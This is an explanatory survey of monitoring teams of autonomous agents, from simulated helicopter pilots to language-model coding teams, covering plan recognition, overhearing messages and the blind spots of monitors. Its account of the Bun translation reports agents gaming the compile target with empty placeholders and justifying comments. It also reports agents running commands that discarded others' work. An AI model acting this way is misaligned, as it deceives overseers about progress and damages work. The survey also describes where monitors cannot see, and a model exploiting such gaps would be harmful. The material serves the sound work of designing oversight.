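# Monitoring deployed teams of autonomous agents: detecting team failures from observed behaviour

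## Agent teams, their plans and the failures a monitor looks for

Team monitoring means watching a group of autonomous agents that share a job and inferring from their visible behaviour whether they are still working on it together. In this literature, an autonomous agent is a program (sometimes a robot) that senses its surroundings and chooses its actions without a person directing each step. The monitor can be a person, a separate program, or one of the agents. Researchers at the University of Southern California developed much of the theory around 2000, using simulated helicopter pilots and soccer players. The subject matters again because companies now run large groups of language-model agents on long software and research jobs, with very few people watching.

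### Two helicopter failures

The theory grew out of programs that kept failing. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) describes two cases from ModSAF, a detailed battlefield simulation for which their group built the helicopter pilots. In the first, three pilots had orders to fly to a way-point, a given position on the map, where two attackers would land and wait while a scout flew ahead to look for the enemy. One attacker's sensor failed, and it never registered the way-point. The other attacker landed, but the one with the failed sensor kept flying behind the scout, towards the enemy.

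In the second run, all three pilots registered the way-point. The scout went forward, found the enemy and sent the attackers a message to join it. One attacker did not receive the message and stayed where it was indefinitely while the other two pilots carried on with the mission.

The group collected dozens of similar reports from the helicopter and soccer teams, and the agents involved never detected that anything was wrong. Each agent took silence from the others as a sign that all was well. People watching the display, however, usually noticed quickly. For example, when one helicopter has landed and another is flying away from it, an observer can see that something is wrong without knowing what plan the first helicopter has switched to.

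The agents missed what a bystander could see because their checks concerned the task, such as whether the way-point had come into view or the scout's message had arrived. The failing attacker ran its way-point check correctly, on input that contained no way-point. Kaminka and Tambe make the same point in an earlier paper, *I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK* (1999): each agent behaves correctly given its own input, and the team still fails. The group rejected the obvious repair, having every pilot keep reporting its state by radio, as impractical. The helicopters operate in hostile territory, the messages would have added too much overhead, and in some of the failures the radio had broken.

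### What a team has to agree on

A team plan is one that several agents should carry out jointly and should agree on at any moment. The helicopters' mission consists of three team plans in order: fly the route, wait at the way-point, and join the scout. Each plan has conditions for starting and ending it. Detecting the way-point ends the flying plan and starts the waiting plan, so an attacker that cannot detect the way-point never leaves the flying plan. The scout's message likewise ends the waiting plan and starts the joining plan. In both failures, an event that should have moved the whole team from one plan to the next moved only part of it.

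Agents that agree on a plan can correctly act differently. In the waiting plan, the attackers sit on the ground while the scout flies. A monitor that compared only the aircraft's movements would raise a false alarm, so it has to compare the plans behind the movements, which takes more work.

The rule that the plans ought to match comes from a teamwork model, a set of general rules, not specific to helicopters or soccer, on what team members must agree on and when they must tell one another. The models of this period draw on two theories: the Joint Intentions Framework, developed by Philip Cohen, Hector Levesque and colleagues, and SharedPlans, by Barbara Grosz, Candace Sidner and Sarit Kraus. Teamwork models built on them require mutual belief in the team's goals and plans, meaning roughly that every member holds the belief and also believes that the others hold it. A "belief" here is an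 entry in the agent's program state. SharedPlans also requires members to verify that their intentions do not conflict with those of their teammates, but Kaminka and Tambe point out that it does not specify how.

STEAM, which Tambe published in 1997, implemented these ideas in software that both the pilots and the soccer players ran. Under STEAM, the members start and end a team plan together by first establishing mutual belief in at least some of the plan's conditions. In the second helicopter story, the scout's message was meant to establish that belief. Kaminka and Tambe wrote in 1999 that the model prevented many failures but was not sufficient. Even if a rule requires the scout to report what it has found, the message won't arrive if the radio is dead.

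Their idea was to reuse STEAM to check the agents' teamwork. The monitor assumes that the agents are a team, derives from the model that all of them should be in the same team plan, and compares this with what they appear to be doing. Any difference is a failure of teamwork, whatever caused it. *Execution Monitoring and Diagnosis in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kaminka, 1999), a short abstract of his doctoral work, returns to the way-point example, this time with the pilots checking on one another in this way. They detected that the team no longer agreed, traced the disagreement to a landmark that only some of them had seen, and recovered.

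### Recognising plans, and being wrong about them

The monitor has to infer a helicopter's plan from its observable actions, because it cannot observe the plan directly. This is called plan recognition. It needs no cooperation from the agents and still works when the radio fails. Its weakness is ambiguity, since different plans can produce the same behaviour and an outside observer cannot tell which plan the agent is following. A helicopter on the ground may be waiting for the scout, or headquarters may have ordered it to halt. A scout flying forward at low altitude may be scouting, or it may have missed the way-point and be flying the old route.

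A monitor that works on guesses can report a failure where there is none (a false positive, or false alarm) or fail to report a real one (a false negative, or miss). Kaminka and Tambe call detection sound if it produces no false alarms and complete if it produces no misses. Neither property is useful alone, since a monitor that never raises an alarm is sound and one that always raises an alarm is complete. Achieving both is hard when behaviour is ambiguous, and the 2000 paper proves that a monitor cannot always do so if it chooses among its guesses only by how much agreement they imply within the team.

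Under these definitions, an alarm is correct if the team's agreement has broken down, even if the monitor is wrong about what each agent is doing. In one of Kaminka and Tambe's trials, the scout found the enemy, but its message reached neither attacker. Acting as monitor, the scout saw that the two attackers weren't moving and guessed that they were under an order to halt, when they were still waiting for its message. The alarm was still correct, because in either case the attackers were not joining the scout, but the wrong guess spoiled the diagnosis. Throughout their trials, Kaminka and Tambe found that an incorrect hypothesis could be good enough to detect a failure but never to explain it.

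### Three ways for a team to fail

A single agent can break because a sensor fails, a message is lost or a program has a bug. The agents can also stop agreeing on the plan, or agree on it entirely and still fail at their task.

These failures overlap. The blind attacker was a broken agent, and when it flew on, it also disagreed with its teammates. A check on agreement is useful because it catches many sensor and radio faults without any model of sensors or radios. Kaminka and Tambe illustrate this with a convoy of cars. Anyone can see that the convoy has broken up if the cars head in different directions, but checking whether their shared direction leads to the destination takes a map. The 1999 paper hypothesizes that judging a relationship between agents is often much easier than judging whether they are acting correctly towards a goal. The helicopter cases fit this hypothesis well, but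 the authors picked them to illustrate the method.

A monitor that checks only for agreement cannot detect a failure that leaves the whole team in agreement. Kaminka and Tambe found this gap when they went through every variant of the two helicopter examples. If the scout never identifies the enemy, it sends no message, and all three pilots stay in the waiting plan while the scout searches forever. If all three miss the way-point, they all fly on together. Every aircraft in the second variant has a fault, but an agreement monitor is working correctly when it stays silent, because the aircraft do not disagree. Detecting such failures also requires monitoring progress towards the goal. They present their method as a complement to that kind of monitoring.

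Teams can also fail by breaking relationships other than agreement. For example, attack helicopters sometimes have to pop up from behind a hill one at a time, so a monitor should raise the alarm when it finds two pilots executing the same plan at once.

Kaminka and Tambe found, in a preliminary result, that upwards of 30% of the failures reported involved a broken relationship between agents. That is reason to take this class of failure seriously, but the figure comes from reports about one group's own agents in two simulations, so it may not hold for other systems. Most of the failures may also have had other causes, with the relationships intact.

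### A team of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads its context window, which consists of its instructions and the record of the work so far, and writes a request to use a tool, for instance to read a file or run a command. A surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the record, and the model continues from there. In a common arrangement, an orchestrating agent splits up a job and hands the pieces to subagents. Each subagent has its own context window, so it can see what the others leave in shared files but not their reasoning.

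*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one such team in unusual detail. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and testing JavaScript code. In May 2026 he had Claude, Anthropic's language model, translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this success story comes from an interested party, though it is also frank about what went wrong.

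Sumner prompted a Claude session, which wrote and edited "workflows", the software's name for loops that assign tasks to other Claudes. For each of 1,448 source files, one agent (the implementer) wrote the Rust version, two reviewers looked for mistakes without seeing the implementer's reasoning, and a fixer applied their corrections. The agents coordinated through two shared documents, one setting out how to translate each pattern of Zig code and the other listing how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. When the translation was finished, the compiler, which turns source code into a program a machine can run, produced about 16,000 errors, which became the next queue of tasks.

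All three kinds of failure occurred, more or less. Single agents made mistakes. For example, one implementer wrote plausible code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice, and a reviewer caught it. Mistakes like this are easy to catch because the team had members whose only job was to look for them.

About two minutes into the full translation run, the agents began undoing each other's work. Several Claudes shared a working copy of the code. One ran a command that sets aside all uncommitted changes in that copy, another ran the command that restores them, and then an agent ran a command that discards uncommitted changes. Each agent was translating its files as instructed, so this was less a disagreement about the plan than a case like the helicopters behind the hill, where individually harmless actions are destructive in combination. Sumner changed the workflow to forbid such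 commands and split the agents across four separate copies.

A team can also fail when its agents agree with one another. Agents on one team, told to get the code to compile, began replacing the functions that would not compile with empty placeholders, which reduces the number of errors, and adding long comments to justify their workarounds. Comparing the agents' plans would probably have shown nothing, because they all misread the instruction in the same way. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Some task failures still got past every check. After the complete test suite had passed on all platforms and Sumner had merged the new code, users and developers ran into 19 known regressions, things that had worked in the old version and no longer did. The team has since fixed them.

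Sumner himself was in the position of the human observer at the helicopter display. He ran about 50 workflows over 11 days, with about 64 Claudes working at once at the peak, and spent most of that time reading the outputs, looking for problems and having Claude change the loops. In the busiest hour the agents committed 695 changes, roughly one every five seconds. Nobody reads code that fast, and he did not try to read all of it. He checked samples by hand and checked that the reviewing agents were catching what they should.

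Other deployments are far larger. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Its source is a post that Anthropic published on 17 September 2026. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report on the same post, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the figure as "over 30,000". The count is Anthropic's own and covers agents, not teams. According to Mint, an automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and sends about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. Checking single actions is sensible, but it would probably have passed everything that the lost attacker did, since flying along a route is normal for a helicopter and was wrong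 here only because a teammate had landed.

The reasons for the older theory apply almost unchanged to teams like these: designers cannot foresee the failures, agents act correctly on bad input, and no monitor can follow every agent in full. Kaminka and Tambe call this last difficulty the monitoring selectivity problem, and it is surely worse with 64 agents than with three. Language-model agents are easier to monitor in one respect, because they leave a written trace of messages and tool calls, while the helicopter observer had little more than speed and altitude. The theory's assumptions about plans are more doubtful. Its guarantees of soundness and completeness require the monitor's hypotheses to include whatever plan an agent is executing, but a language-model agent makes up many of its steps as it goes. Nobody would have thought to put "replace the function with a placeholder" in a library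 of permitted plans. The basic results also assume that all members share every team plan, while Sumner at his peak had four workflows running side by side. Finally, the pilots all ran STEAM, which was built to keep them in agreement, so a monitor could treat disagreements as accidents and prefer explanations with few of them. Language-model agents have instructions in prose, which they may misread or ignore, and their own reports may be wrong.

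## Writing down the plan and the team

A monitor can detect that a helicopter has left its plan only if it has a description of the plan to compare with the helicopter's behaviour. It also needs a record of which agents belong together, since a scout and an attacker should match in some respects and differ in others. Someone has to write all this down before the agents start work.

### The evacuation team

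Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, worked with a team of agents that rehearses evacuating civilians from a threatened place. A human commander enters the positions of the civilians, safe areas and other key points. Simulated helicopters then fly together to collect the civilians. The team has 11 to 20 agents from four research groups. In the 11-agent version, eight agents fly helicopters, one takes the commander's orders, one searches databases for enemy threats and one plans routes around them.

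The groups had built and deployed these agents before anyone combined them, and the agents ran on machines in different parts of the country. During trial runs, operators in different states sometimes had to phone one another frantically to find out whether the mission was working.

To make a team of the agents, the researchers gave each one a proxy, a program that coordinates with the other agents' proxies under the rules of STEAM. All the proxies follow the same team-oriented program. It contains a plan hierarchy (the tree of plans and sub-plans, with the permitted order of steps), a team hierarchy (the division of the team into subteams and members) and an assignment of a team or subteam to each plan. The evacuation program has about 40 team plans. Here is a small part of its team hierarchy:

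```
TASK FORCE
├─ ROUTE PLANNER
├─ FLIGHT TEAM
│  ├─ ESCORT
│  └─ TRANSPORT
└─ ...
```

Here is part of the plan hierarchy, with the responsible team in brackets. Numbered steps run in order, and the two at the bottom run in parallel.

```
Evacuate [TASK FORCE]
├─ 1 Process-Orders [TASK FORCE]
└─ 2 Execute-Mission [TASK FORCE]
     ├─ 1 Fly-Flight-Plan [FLIGHT TEAM]
     └─ 2 Landing-Zone-Maneuvers [FLIGHT TEAM]
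          ├─ Escort-Operations [ESCORT]
          └─ Transport-Operations [TRANSPORT]
```

A transport pilot is always on one path from the top of the plan tree to the bottom. While it picks up civilians, it is executing Evacuate and Execute-Mission with every other agent, Landing-Zone-Maneuvers with the escorts and other transports, and Transport-Operations with only the other transports. A monitor should therefore compare the pilot with the route planner on two plans, with an escort on three, and with another transport on all four. Escorts can be in Escort-Operations at that moment without any failure, but if another transport is still in Fly-Flight-Plan, the Flight Team's members are no longer executing the same team plan.

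The programmer must also supply information that the trees leave out, which Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues describe in *Toward Team-Oriented Programming*. For every team plan, the programmer states when the team should start it, and when it has succeeded, become impossible or stopped mattering. The programmer also states constraints between subteams, for example that the transports must not begin the pickup until the escorts have reached their hiding places and begun to observe. A monitor that had only the trees would miss a transport landing too early, because the transport would be executing the right plan with the right teammates.

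The programmer doesn't have to describe how an agent does its own work. For instance, the evacuation program has a step for obtaining the commander's orders but doesn't describe how the responsible agent obtains them. Kaminka and colleagues also need only the names of the key steps for monitoring. This keeps the model short, but the monitor can't detect a mistake inside a step that the model only names. Names can also be ambiguous. A plan named Land-Troops occurs twice in the evacuation, once for picking people up and once for dropping them off, so the model needs two entries, and a message that mentions Land-Troops could refer to either.

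### Relationships between agents

The trees are mainly useful for checking whether agents that share a team plan are executing the same one. Kaminka and Tambe define a relationship more broadly, as any relation between the states of several agents, where a state can include beliefs, goals, plans and actions. Their monitoring system uses four types of relationship.

Agreement on a team plan is what broke down when one attacker landed at the way-point and the other flew on.

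Mutual exclusion means that two agents must not execute the same plan at the same time. For example, in some versions of their plan, the attack helicopters behind the hill must take turns to rise and fire, but they sometimes rise together because communication is limited.

Role similarity means that agents with the same role should act similarly, even where the team plan leaves each of them to choose. In one run, three helicopters had to take off and leave on a mission, but one pilot failed to process its mission statement correctly and hovered over the base while the others left. All three had selected the same team plan, so the check on agreement did not reveal the failure. The hovering pilot detected it by comparing its own way of flying with that of a teammate who shared its role as a subordinate in the formation.

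A formation specifies the distances and speeds that members of a group should keep relative to one another. Pynadath and colleagues list coordinated flight among the evacuation pilots' abilities, in which a pilot receives the name of another aircraft and the distance, angle and relative altitude at which to follow it. A monitor whose model contains the same three numbers can check the formation from the aircraft's positions without inferring the pilots' plans, as long as it knows when the formation applies.

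Behaviour alone doesn't show which relationship applies. In the group's soccer teams, the 11 players belong to four subteams: attackers, midfielders, defenders, and a goalie subteam made up of the goalkeeper and two close defenders. Suppose a monitor finds two players executing the Defend plan. If both are defenders, they are in agreement, as they should be, but if one is an attacker, mutual exclusion has failed because the attacker is executing another subteam's plan.

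Similarly, when one helicopter behind the hill fires while the other hides, they are following the exclusion rule, but a role-similarity check would probably raise an alarm because two agents with the same role are doing very different things. A wide gap between escorts and transports may break the formation on the way out but be normal at the landing zone, where they have different jobs. The model therefore has to attach each relationship to particular agents and plans, because a general rule that the team should "stay together" would raise alarms throughout a correct mission.

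The relationships also differ in how much work they take to write down. For agreement and exclusion, the monitor only has to test whether two plans are the same. Role similarity needs a measure of how alike two plans are, and Kaminka and Tambe found that such measures seem to depend on the domain and the task, so a designer can't easily reuse them. They also warn that not every difference is a real failure. A role-similarity alarm is a reason to look more closely, but it is much weaker evidence of failure than a disagreement about a team plan.

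### Where the model comes from

The monitor's model for the evacuation took almost no work to build. Kaminka and colleagues assume that whoever deploys the monitor also wrote the team-oriented program, which already contains the plans, the teams and the assignments. People sometimes criticise plan recognition for assuming a correct plan library, and the researchers reply that their application fully satisfies this assumption. The agents need the program in order to coordinate, so their behaviour should stay close to it.

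That claim is fair for this application, but a program can allow more than one correct course of action. In *Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members*, Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues let the evacuation team change its plan during a run. Two of the 40 team plans are optional, and if the route planner takes too long to answer, the proxies can decide together to skip route planning. A monitor that treated every step as required would report a sensible decision as a deviation.

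The published extracts from the program also differ. Tambe and colleagues assign Fly-Flight-Plan to the whole Task Force, whereas the 2002 paper assigns it to the Flight Team. This may be a revision of the program or only a simplification in a diagram, but it would affect when a monitor should raise the alarm. If the plan belongs to the Task Force, the monitor should raise the alarm when the route planner isn't taking part along with the pilots, but the route planner has no part in a plan that belongs to the Flight Team. An operator, meaning the person or organisation that deploys the agents and answers for them, has to update the monitor whenever such an assignment changes.

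Where no such program exists, an expert can write the model. Devaney and Ram, whose work Kaminka and colleagues discuss, recognised military tactics using libraries of team plans that domain experts had verified. An expert can add information that a program may not contain, such as how long a step usually takes or which shortcuts are harmless. Writing the model takes the expert time, and so does updating it whenever the system changes. Because the model has no link to the running system, nobody gets a warning when the two no longer match.

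Writing a library also takes some understanding of how the monitor will use it, which an expert on helicopters or software may lack. For example, *Hypothesis Pruning and Ranking for Large Plan Recognition Problems* (Sukthankar and Sycara, 2008) repeats Christopher Geib's suggestion to avoid plans that begin with the same set of actions in no fixed order, because they enormously increase the number of possible explanations for what the monitor observes.

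If somebody has kept records of earlier runs, they can supply parts of the model with little effort. Kaminka and colleagues could take the average durations of plans from such records, and also used them to learn which steps the agents announce. A model built this way is less reliable when conditions differ from those of the earlier runs. The travelling plans took from 15 seconds to almost two minutes, depending on the route. The route planner normally answered within a few seconds, but when it crashed, the other agents waited a long time before giving up on it. Moving the agents from a local network to machines on different continents could also change the response times.

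A more serious weakness is that the predictions were much less useful in two of the ten runs, in which agents crashed or stopped responding more often than usual. The researchers had learned the predictions from successful runs, so they did not cover the messages that a team sends while it detects a failure and recovers. Crashes can't fully explain the drop, because some other runs with failures didn't show it, but learning only from successful runs is still a drawback for a monitor meant to detect failures.

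An operator would do best to take the structure from the program, take the durations from earlier runs, and have an expert add the exceptions.

### Teams that change during the task

A team's members can change while it works. In the evacuation, if an agent fails, the proxies find another member with similar abilities to take over. The lowest level of the team hierarchy therefore consists of roles, such as obtaining the orders, and the programmer or the software assigns agents to them separately. If the model listed only agents, the monitor would report the substitute as an intruder.

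A substitution doesn't change the team's structure. Sukthankar and Sycara deal with larger changes, in which teams split, merge or disband, as military units do. They represent each agent as belonging to only one team at a time. Each plan is a tree with observable behaviours, such as advancing or attacking, at the lowest level and the number of agents the team needs to begin at the top.

Two special types of node change the team's membership. At a SPLIT node, the team sends subteams of stated sizes to carry out other plans in parallel. At a RECRUIT node, the team waits for other teams to release agents until it has enough members. One example, Plan039, starts with four agents and includes a split that sends four agents to one plan and two to another. The split takes six agents, so the team has to recruit before it can split.

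An observer sees a split or a recruitment only as a change in the number of agents performing a behaviour. In another of their examples, a plan for six agents sends two of them to a different plan partway through. If a team of six shrinks to four while two agents begin a behaviour that can start the other plan, a split is a good explanation, and a monitor needn't treat the two as having abandoned their team.

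In simulations with 100 agents, the method took an average of 0.14 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer of the time. However, the simulations used random plans, and the method requires knowing which agents are in which team at each moment. A monitor can often infer this from the positions of physical agents. Language-model agents have no positions, but the software that starts a subagent can record which agent requested it, which is probably more reliable than inferring teams from positions.

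Sukthankar and Sycara treat a breakdown of teamwork as the abandonment of a plan, and if the agents then resolve their disagreement, the method detects a new plan. This representation has a drawback for a monitor that looks for failures, because an operator would rather see a single plan with a disagreement in the middle, and how long the disagreement lasted.

### A model for four coding agents

The same method can describe a small team of language-model agents. Take an invented example in which a planner, two coders and a reviewer have to let the customers of an online shop download their invoices. Coder A writes the part that runs on the server, and Coder B writes the web page. The two parts have to fit together, so the planner first writes an interface file, which fixes what the page sends to the server and what it gets back. The team hierarchy is simple: the Coding Team consists of the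 planner, the reviewer and a subteam of two coders. The plan hierarchy looks like this:

```
Add-Invoice-Download [CODING TEAM]
├─ 1 Plan [CODING TEAM]
│    └─ Write-Interface [PLANNER]
├─ 2 Build [CODING TEAM]
│    ├─ Build-Server [CODER A]
│    └─ Build-Page [CODER B]
├─ 3 Review [CODING TEAM]   (back to 2 after a rejection)
│    └─ Check-Changes [REVIEWER]
└─ 4 Merge [CODING TEAM]
     └─ Merge-Changes [PLANNER]
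```

The four stages are team plans, even though only one or two agents work in each. All four agents must agree on the current stage and on the current version of the interface file. A coder that keeps editing during Review is like the attacker that flew past the way-point.

The planner hands work to the coders, and the coders hand finished work to the reviewer. The reviewer returns rejected work to the coder responsible and reports approvals to the planner. A coder that wants to change the interface must ask the planner, which issues a new version and sends the whole team back to Build. The coders may not agree on a change among themselves, because the reviewer would then check their work against an outdated file.

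Each agent may edit only its own part of the project. Coder A edits the server folder, Coder B the page folder, and the planner the interface file. The reviewer writes comments but does not change code. During Merge, the planner may combine the approved changes but not rewrite them.

Every stage needs a condition that ends it:

- Plan ends when the interface file has a version number and both coders have confirmed that they have read that version.
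- Build ends when both coders have submitted their work, their tests pass and no existing test has disappeared.
- Review ends when the reviewer has accepted or rejected both parts and named the version of the interface it used.
- Merge ends when the combined program passes all its tests.

If a coder reports that the interface can't work, the team goes back to Plan, and if the operator withdraws the request, everything stops. End conditions need more thought than the rest of the model. A Build stage that ended as soon as the compiler stopped reporting errors would have accepted the empty placeholders from the Bun translation. The conditions above would still accept a placeholder for a function that no test covers, so the reviewer needs an explicit instruction to look for placeholders.

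The other relationships apply here too. If the full test suite resets a shared test database, only one agent may run it at a time, which is mutual exclusion. Both coders should run their own tests before they submit, so a check for role similarity would detect when one skips them and the other doesn't. The nearest thing to a formation is a limit on how far each coder's copy of the code may fall behind the shared version.

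The framework, the software that carries out the agents' tool requests, already records some of what a monitor needs to check these rules. It can log which agent made each request, when, and with what result, but it generally doesn't record why the request was made or whether the team's rules forbid it.

| Part of the model | What the framework can usually record | What the operator must add |
|---|---|---|
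| Hand-offs | Sender, recipient, time and content | Which hand-offs are permissible, unless the code already restricts them |
| Editing | Requests to change files, with the file names | Which agent owns which folder |
| Current stage | The step, if a programmer fixed the steps in code | Names and end conditions for the stages |
| Interface version | That an agent opened the file | That all four agents must use the same version |
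| Shared test database | When each test run started and finished | That two runs must not overlap |
| Coders' own tests | The commands and their results | That both coders must run them before submitting |

The record of edits can be incomplete because an agent that is allowed to run general commands can change a file without making an edit request. The operator should also check the project's version history, which shows what changed. The history may not show which agent made a change if several work in one copy of the code, as the Claudes did on Bun until Sumner separated them.

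How much of the middle column is available depends mostly on how the operator set up the team. If a programmer wrote the order of work into code, as in the workflows for Bun, that code is the closest modern equivalent of a team-oriented program, and the monitor can read the stages from it. If the planner agent decides on the stages as it works, the framework may log only prose messages. The operator then has to make the planner announce each change of stage in a fixed form and make the other agents confirm it.

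The agents' instructions and the monitor's rules should come from the same file. If the operator assigns Coder B a second folder in its instructions but doesn't update the monitor's rules, the monitor will report every correct edit in that folder as a deviation.

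## Choosing what to observe

A monitor with a good model of the plan still needs evidence of what the agents are doing. It can have them report their state, intercept the messages they already send one another, or observe their actions and the effects. Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe had to choose among these methods when they built Overseer, the program that monitored the evacuation team.

### Reports, messages and actions

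In report-based monitoring, every agent sends its state to the monitor, either at regular intervals or whenever the state changes. If the reports are correct and arrive, the monitor doesn't have to infer the agents' states. The drawback is the number of messages, which Kaminka and colleagues put at about 50,000 for 11 agents reporting regularly during a 15-minute run, or roughly five per agent per second. With 20 agents, the number nearly doubles. If the 11 agents report only when they start or end a plan, they send about 2,000. By comparison, they exchange about 100 routine messages to do their work.

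A modern network could easily carry 50,000 short messages in fifteen minutes, so part of this argument is dated. The researchers' second objection, that the monitor has to process every message it receives, is less dated.

Overhearing uses only the 100 routine messages. Agents send them because STEAM requires any agent that privately learns something that ends a team plan to tell the rest of the team that the plan is over and why. In a log from September 1999, for instance, the proxy of the agent that takes the commander's orders tells the whole team to end a plan called "determine-number-of-helos" because the number is now known. The monitor gets the sender, recipients, plan and reason from this one message, without adding work for the agents or traffic to the network.

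The weakness of overhearing is that agents rarely send messages. Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, in *Monitoring Deployed Agent Teams*, counted about one message for every twenty changes of state, and some agents sent only one or two messages in a whole run. Usually only the first agent to notice that a plan is over announces it. The monitor can't tell from that message whether the others acted on it, and in the second helicopter failure one of them didn't. A message that ends a plan also doesn't always reveal which plan the sender will choose next. People new to the task who followed the team through its messages were right only about 60% of the time. Lost messages are less of a problem for overhearing than for reports, because the monitor can infer some of what it missed. The researchers tested this with 10% of the messages lost.

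Outward actions are evidence that doesn't depend on what the agents communicate. A helicopter on the ground has landed, whatever its pilot reports and whether or not its radio works. But actions can be ambiguous, and a monitor has to be in a position to see them. A monitor hundreds of miles from a team can't see an agent display information on a console, which is why *A Fly on the Wall*, by Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, calls listening to messages the main cost-effective technique for such teams.

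Sometimes the effects of an action are visible when the action isn't. For example, the authorities can't watch black-market sales, but they can detect the money laundering that follows (Criado and Such, 2015, *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*).

### Changing agents that already run

Monitoring through reports also requires someone to change the agents. The evacuation agents ran in several government laboratories and universities, and no central server controlled them, so any change required separate work on each type of proxy. Extra reporting also interfered with the carefully designed timing of the agents' tasks, which created more work for their developers. Other applications used the same proxies, and a change that suited the evacuation could have caused problems for them.

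This work has to be repeated, because different uses of a monitor need different information. An operator who wants to display the team's progress needs the agents' current plans, while one who is looking for the cause of a failure may need their beliefs. If the agents send only the information requested earlier, they have to be changed again for each new question, whereas with overhearing only the monitor has to change.

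Kaminka and colleagues still saw some use for reports. They wrote that where agents can send a few well-chosen messages for the monitor's benefit, these make its task easier. An operator can often get language-model agents to send such messages by adding a sentence to their instructions, which is much easier than modifying software in several laboratories. But the model also reads that sentence while it works, and this may change how it does the work, so the operator should test the team again after adding it. An operator who rents agents from another company may not be able to change their instructions.

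### Trusting the messages

Kaminka and colleagues assume that the agents are truthful to one another, don't try to deceive the monitor, and don't hide their messages from it, for example by encrypting them. Overseer can therefore treat a message as certain. If an agent announces that a plan has ended, Overseer sets the probability that the agent has left that plan to 1.

They thought this was safe because the team's operator or one of its members deploys the monitor. The agents are on the same side as the monitor, and their teammates rely on the messages they send.

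The assumption rules out deception but not mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that the monitor fails along with the team if an agent accidentally sends a wrong message or the agents' clocks disagree. A message that misleads an agent's teammates also misleads the monitor, so catching the mistake requires evidence from outside the conversation, such as the position of an aircraft.

The way the proxies worked probably did more to justify the assumption than who deployed the monitor. STEAM generated messages automatically from a proxy's recorded beliefs, so a proxy announced that a plan had ended only when its record said so. Language models write their messages as free text, with no comparable link to a record. Their operator usually deploys the monitor too, but that doesn't make the messages reliable. The models may also communicate through a channel that nobody has thought to log.

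### Violations that look like compliance

Some failures are undetectable because the available evidence is the same whether or not they occur. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) analyses this problem for norms, which are rules that require or forbid agents to do something between a starting condition and a deadline.

They describe a monitor by the set Φ of yes-or-no questions that it can ask about the state of the world at any moment. Two states are indistinguishable if they give the same answers to every question in Φ. With *k* questions there are at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> kinds of state that the monitor can tell apart. Two runs of the system, ρ and ρ′, are indistinguishable if they match at every step:

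$$\rho \sim_\Phi \rho' \iff \rho[i] \sim_\Phi \rho'[i] \text{ for every step } i$$

To judge a run, the monitor has to consider every run that would produce the same observations. It reports a violation if all of these runs break the rule, and compliance if none do. If only some do, the result is undefined, however much computation the monitor uses.

Their example is a ring road with a 60 mph limit between two points. Cars drive at 60, 70 or 80 mph, and a camera between the points can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70 mph.

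| Car's speed | Faster than 70? | Breaks the limit? | What the monitor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | No | No | Undefined |
| 70 mph | No | Yes | Undefined |
| 80 mph | Yes | Yes | Violation |

The car at 70 mph escapes detection because the camera cannot distinguish it from the car at 60. The operator of the road can buy a better camera, which amounts to adding a question to Φ. Alechina and colleagues prove that adding questions never enlarges the set of undecidable runs. Alternatively, the operator can enforce a weaker rule that the camera can check, in this case a limit of 70. Every violation of the weaker rule also violates the original one, so the monitor never flags a driver who obeyed the original rule, but it misses everyone driving at 70. In the terms used for team failures, detection is sound but not complete. Stopping every car that might be over the original limit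 would make detection complete, but it would also stop all the cars at 60.

The same method applies to when a rule starts and stops. To avoid false accusations, the monitor should begin enforcing a prohibition only when its observations guarantee that the starting condition holds, and stop as soon as the deadline may have passed. Alechina and colleagues prove that weakening a rule this way catches as many violations as any approximation that produces no false accusations, although computing the weakened rule can take time exponential in the size of the rules.

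The invented coding team has a similar problem with the rule that all four agents must use the current interface file. Suppose the framework logs that Coder B opened the file, but not which version it read. The monitor then can't tell whether Coder B read the old version or the new one. Logging the version number solves this, but Coder B could still read the new version and carry on using the old one, which remains in its context window. To detect that, the monitor has to look at the code that Coder B writes.

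### Inferring actions that nobody saw

A monitor can recover some unseen actions by elimination. In Criado and Such's running example, three robots move between six offices, and a robot may not enter an office that another robot occupies. Cameras film only some corridors. Robot 1 starts in office A, robot 2 in D and robot 3 in E. In the first step, robot 1 goes from A to B in front of a camera, while robots 2 and 3 go to A through corridors without cameras. Robots 2 and 3 broke the rule, because robot 1 was still in A when they set off, but the monitor saw only robot 1's move.

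In the next step, a camera films robot 3 travelling from A to B. Robot 3 must therefore have been in A, and it could only have got there from E in one step by entering while robot 1 occupied A. Robot 2 never appears on camera, but the corridors from D lead only to A and E, which were both occupied. Robot 2 therefore broke the rule, although the monitor can't determine which office it entered.

Criado and Such simulated up to 250 robots moving at random in buildings with up to 500 offices. They compared a conventional monitor, which uses only what the cameras film, with one that also uses this reasoning.

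| Share of corridors filmed | Violations found from footage alone | Violations found with inference |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% |

The right-hand column includes violations, like robot 2's, where the monitor can't determine exactly what the robot did. These came from a fast, approximate version of the method, because working through every combination of possible actions takes too long for large buildings.

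The inference found nothing in these simulations when there were no cameras. It also depends on a complete list of what each agent can do. That list is easy to write for a robot in a corridor, but a language-model agent that may run any command has far more options, and elimination will seldom leave only one. Permissions help because if only Coder A's account can write to the server folder, a change there identifies Coder A even when nobody logged the edit. The weaker kind of inference also works. No agent may change code during Review, so any code change at that stage breaks a rule, whoever made it.

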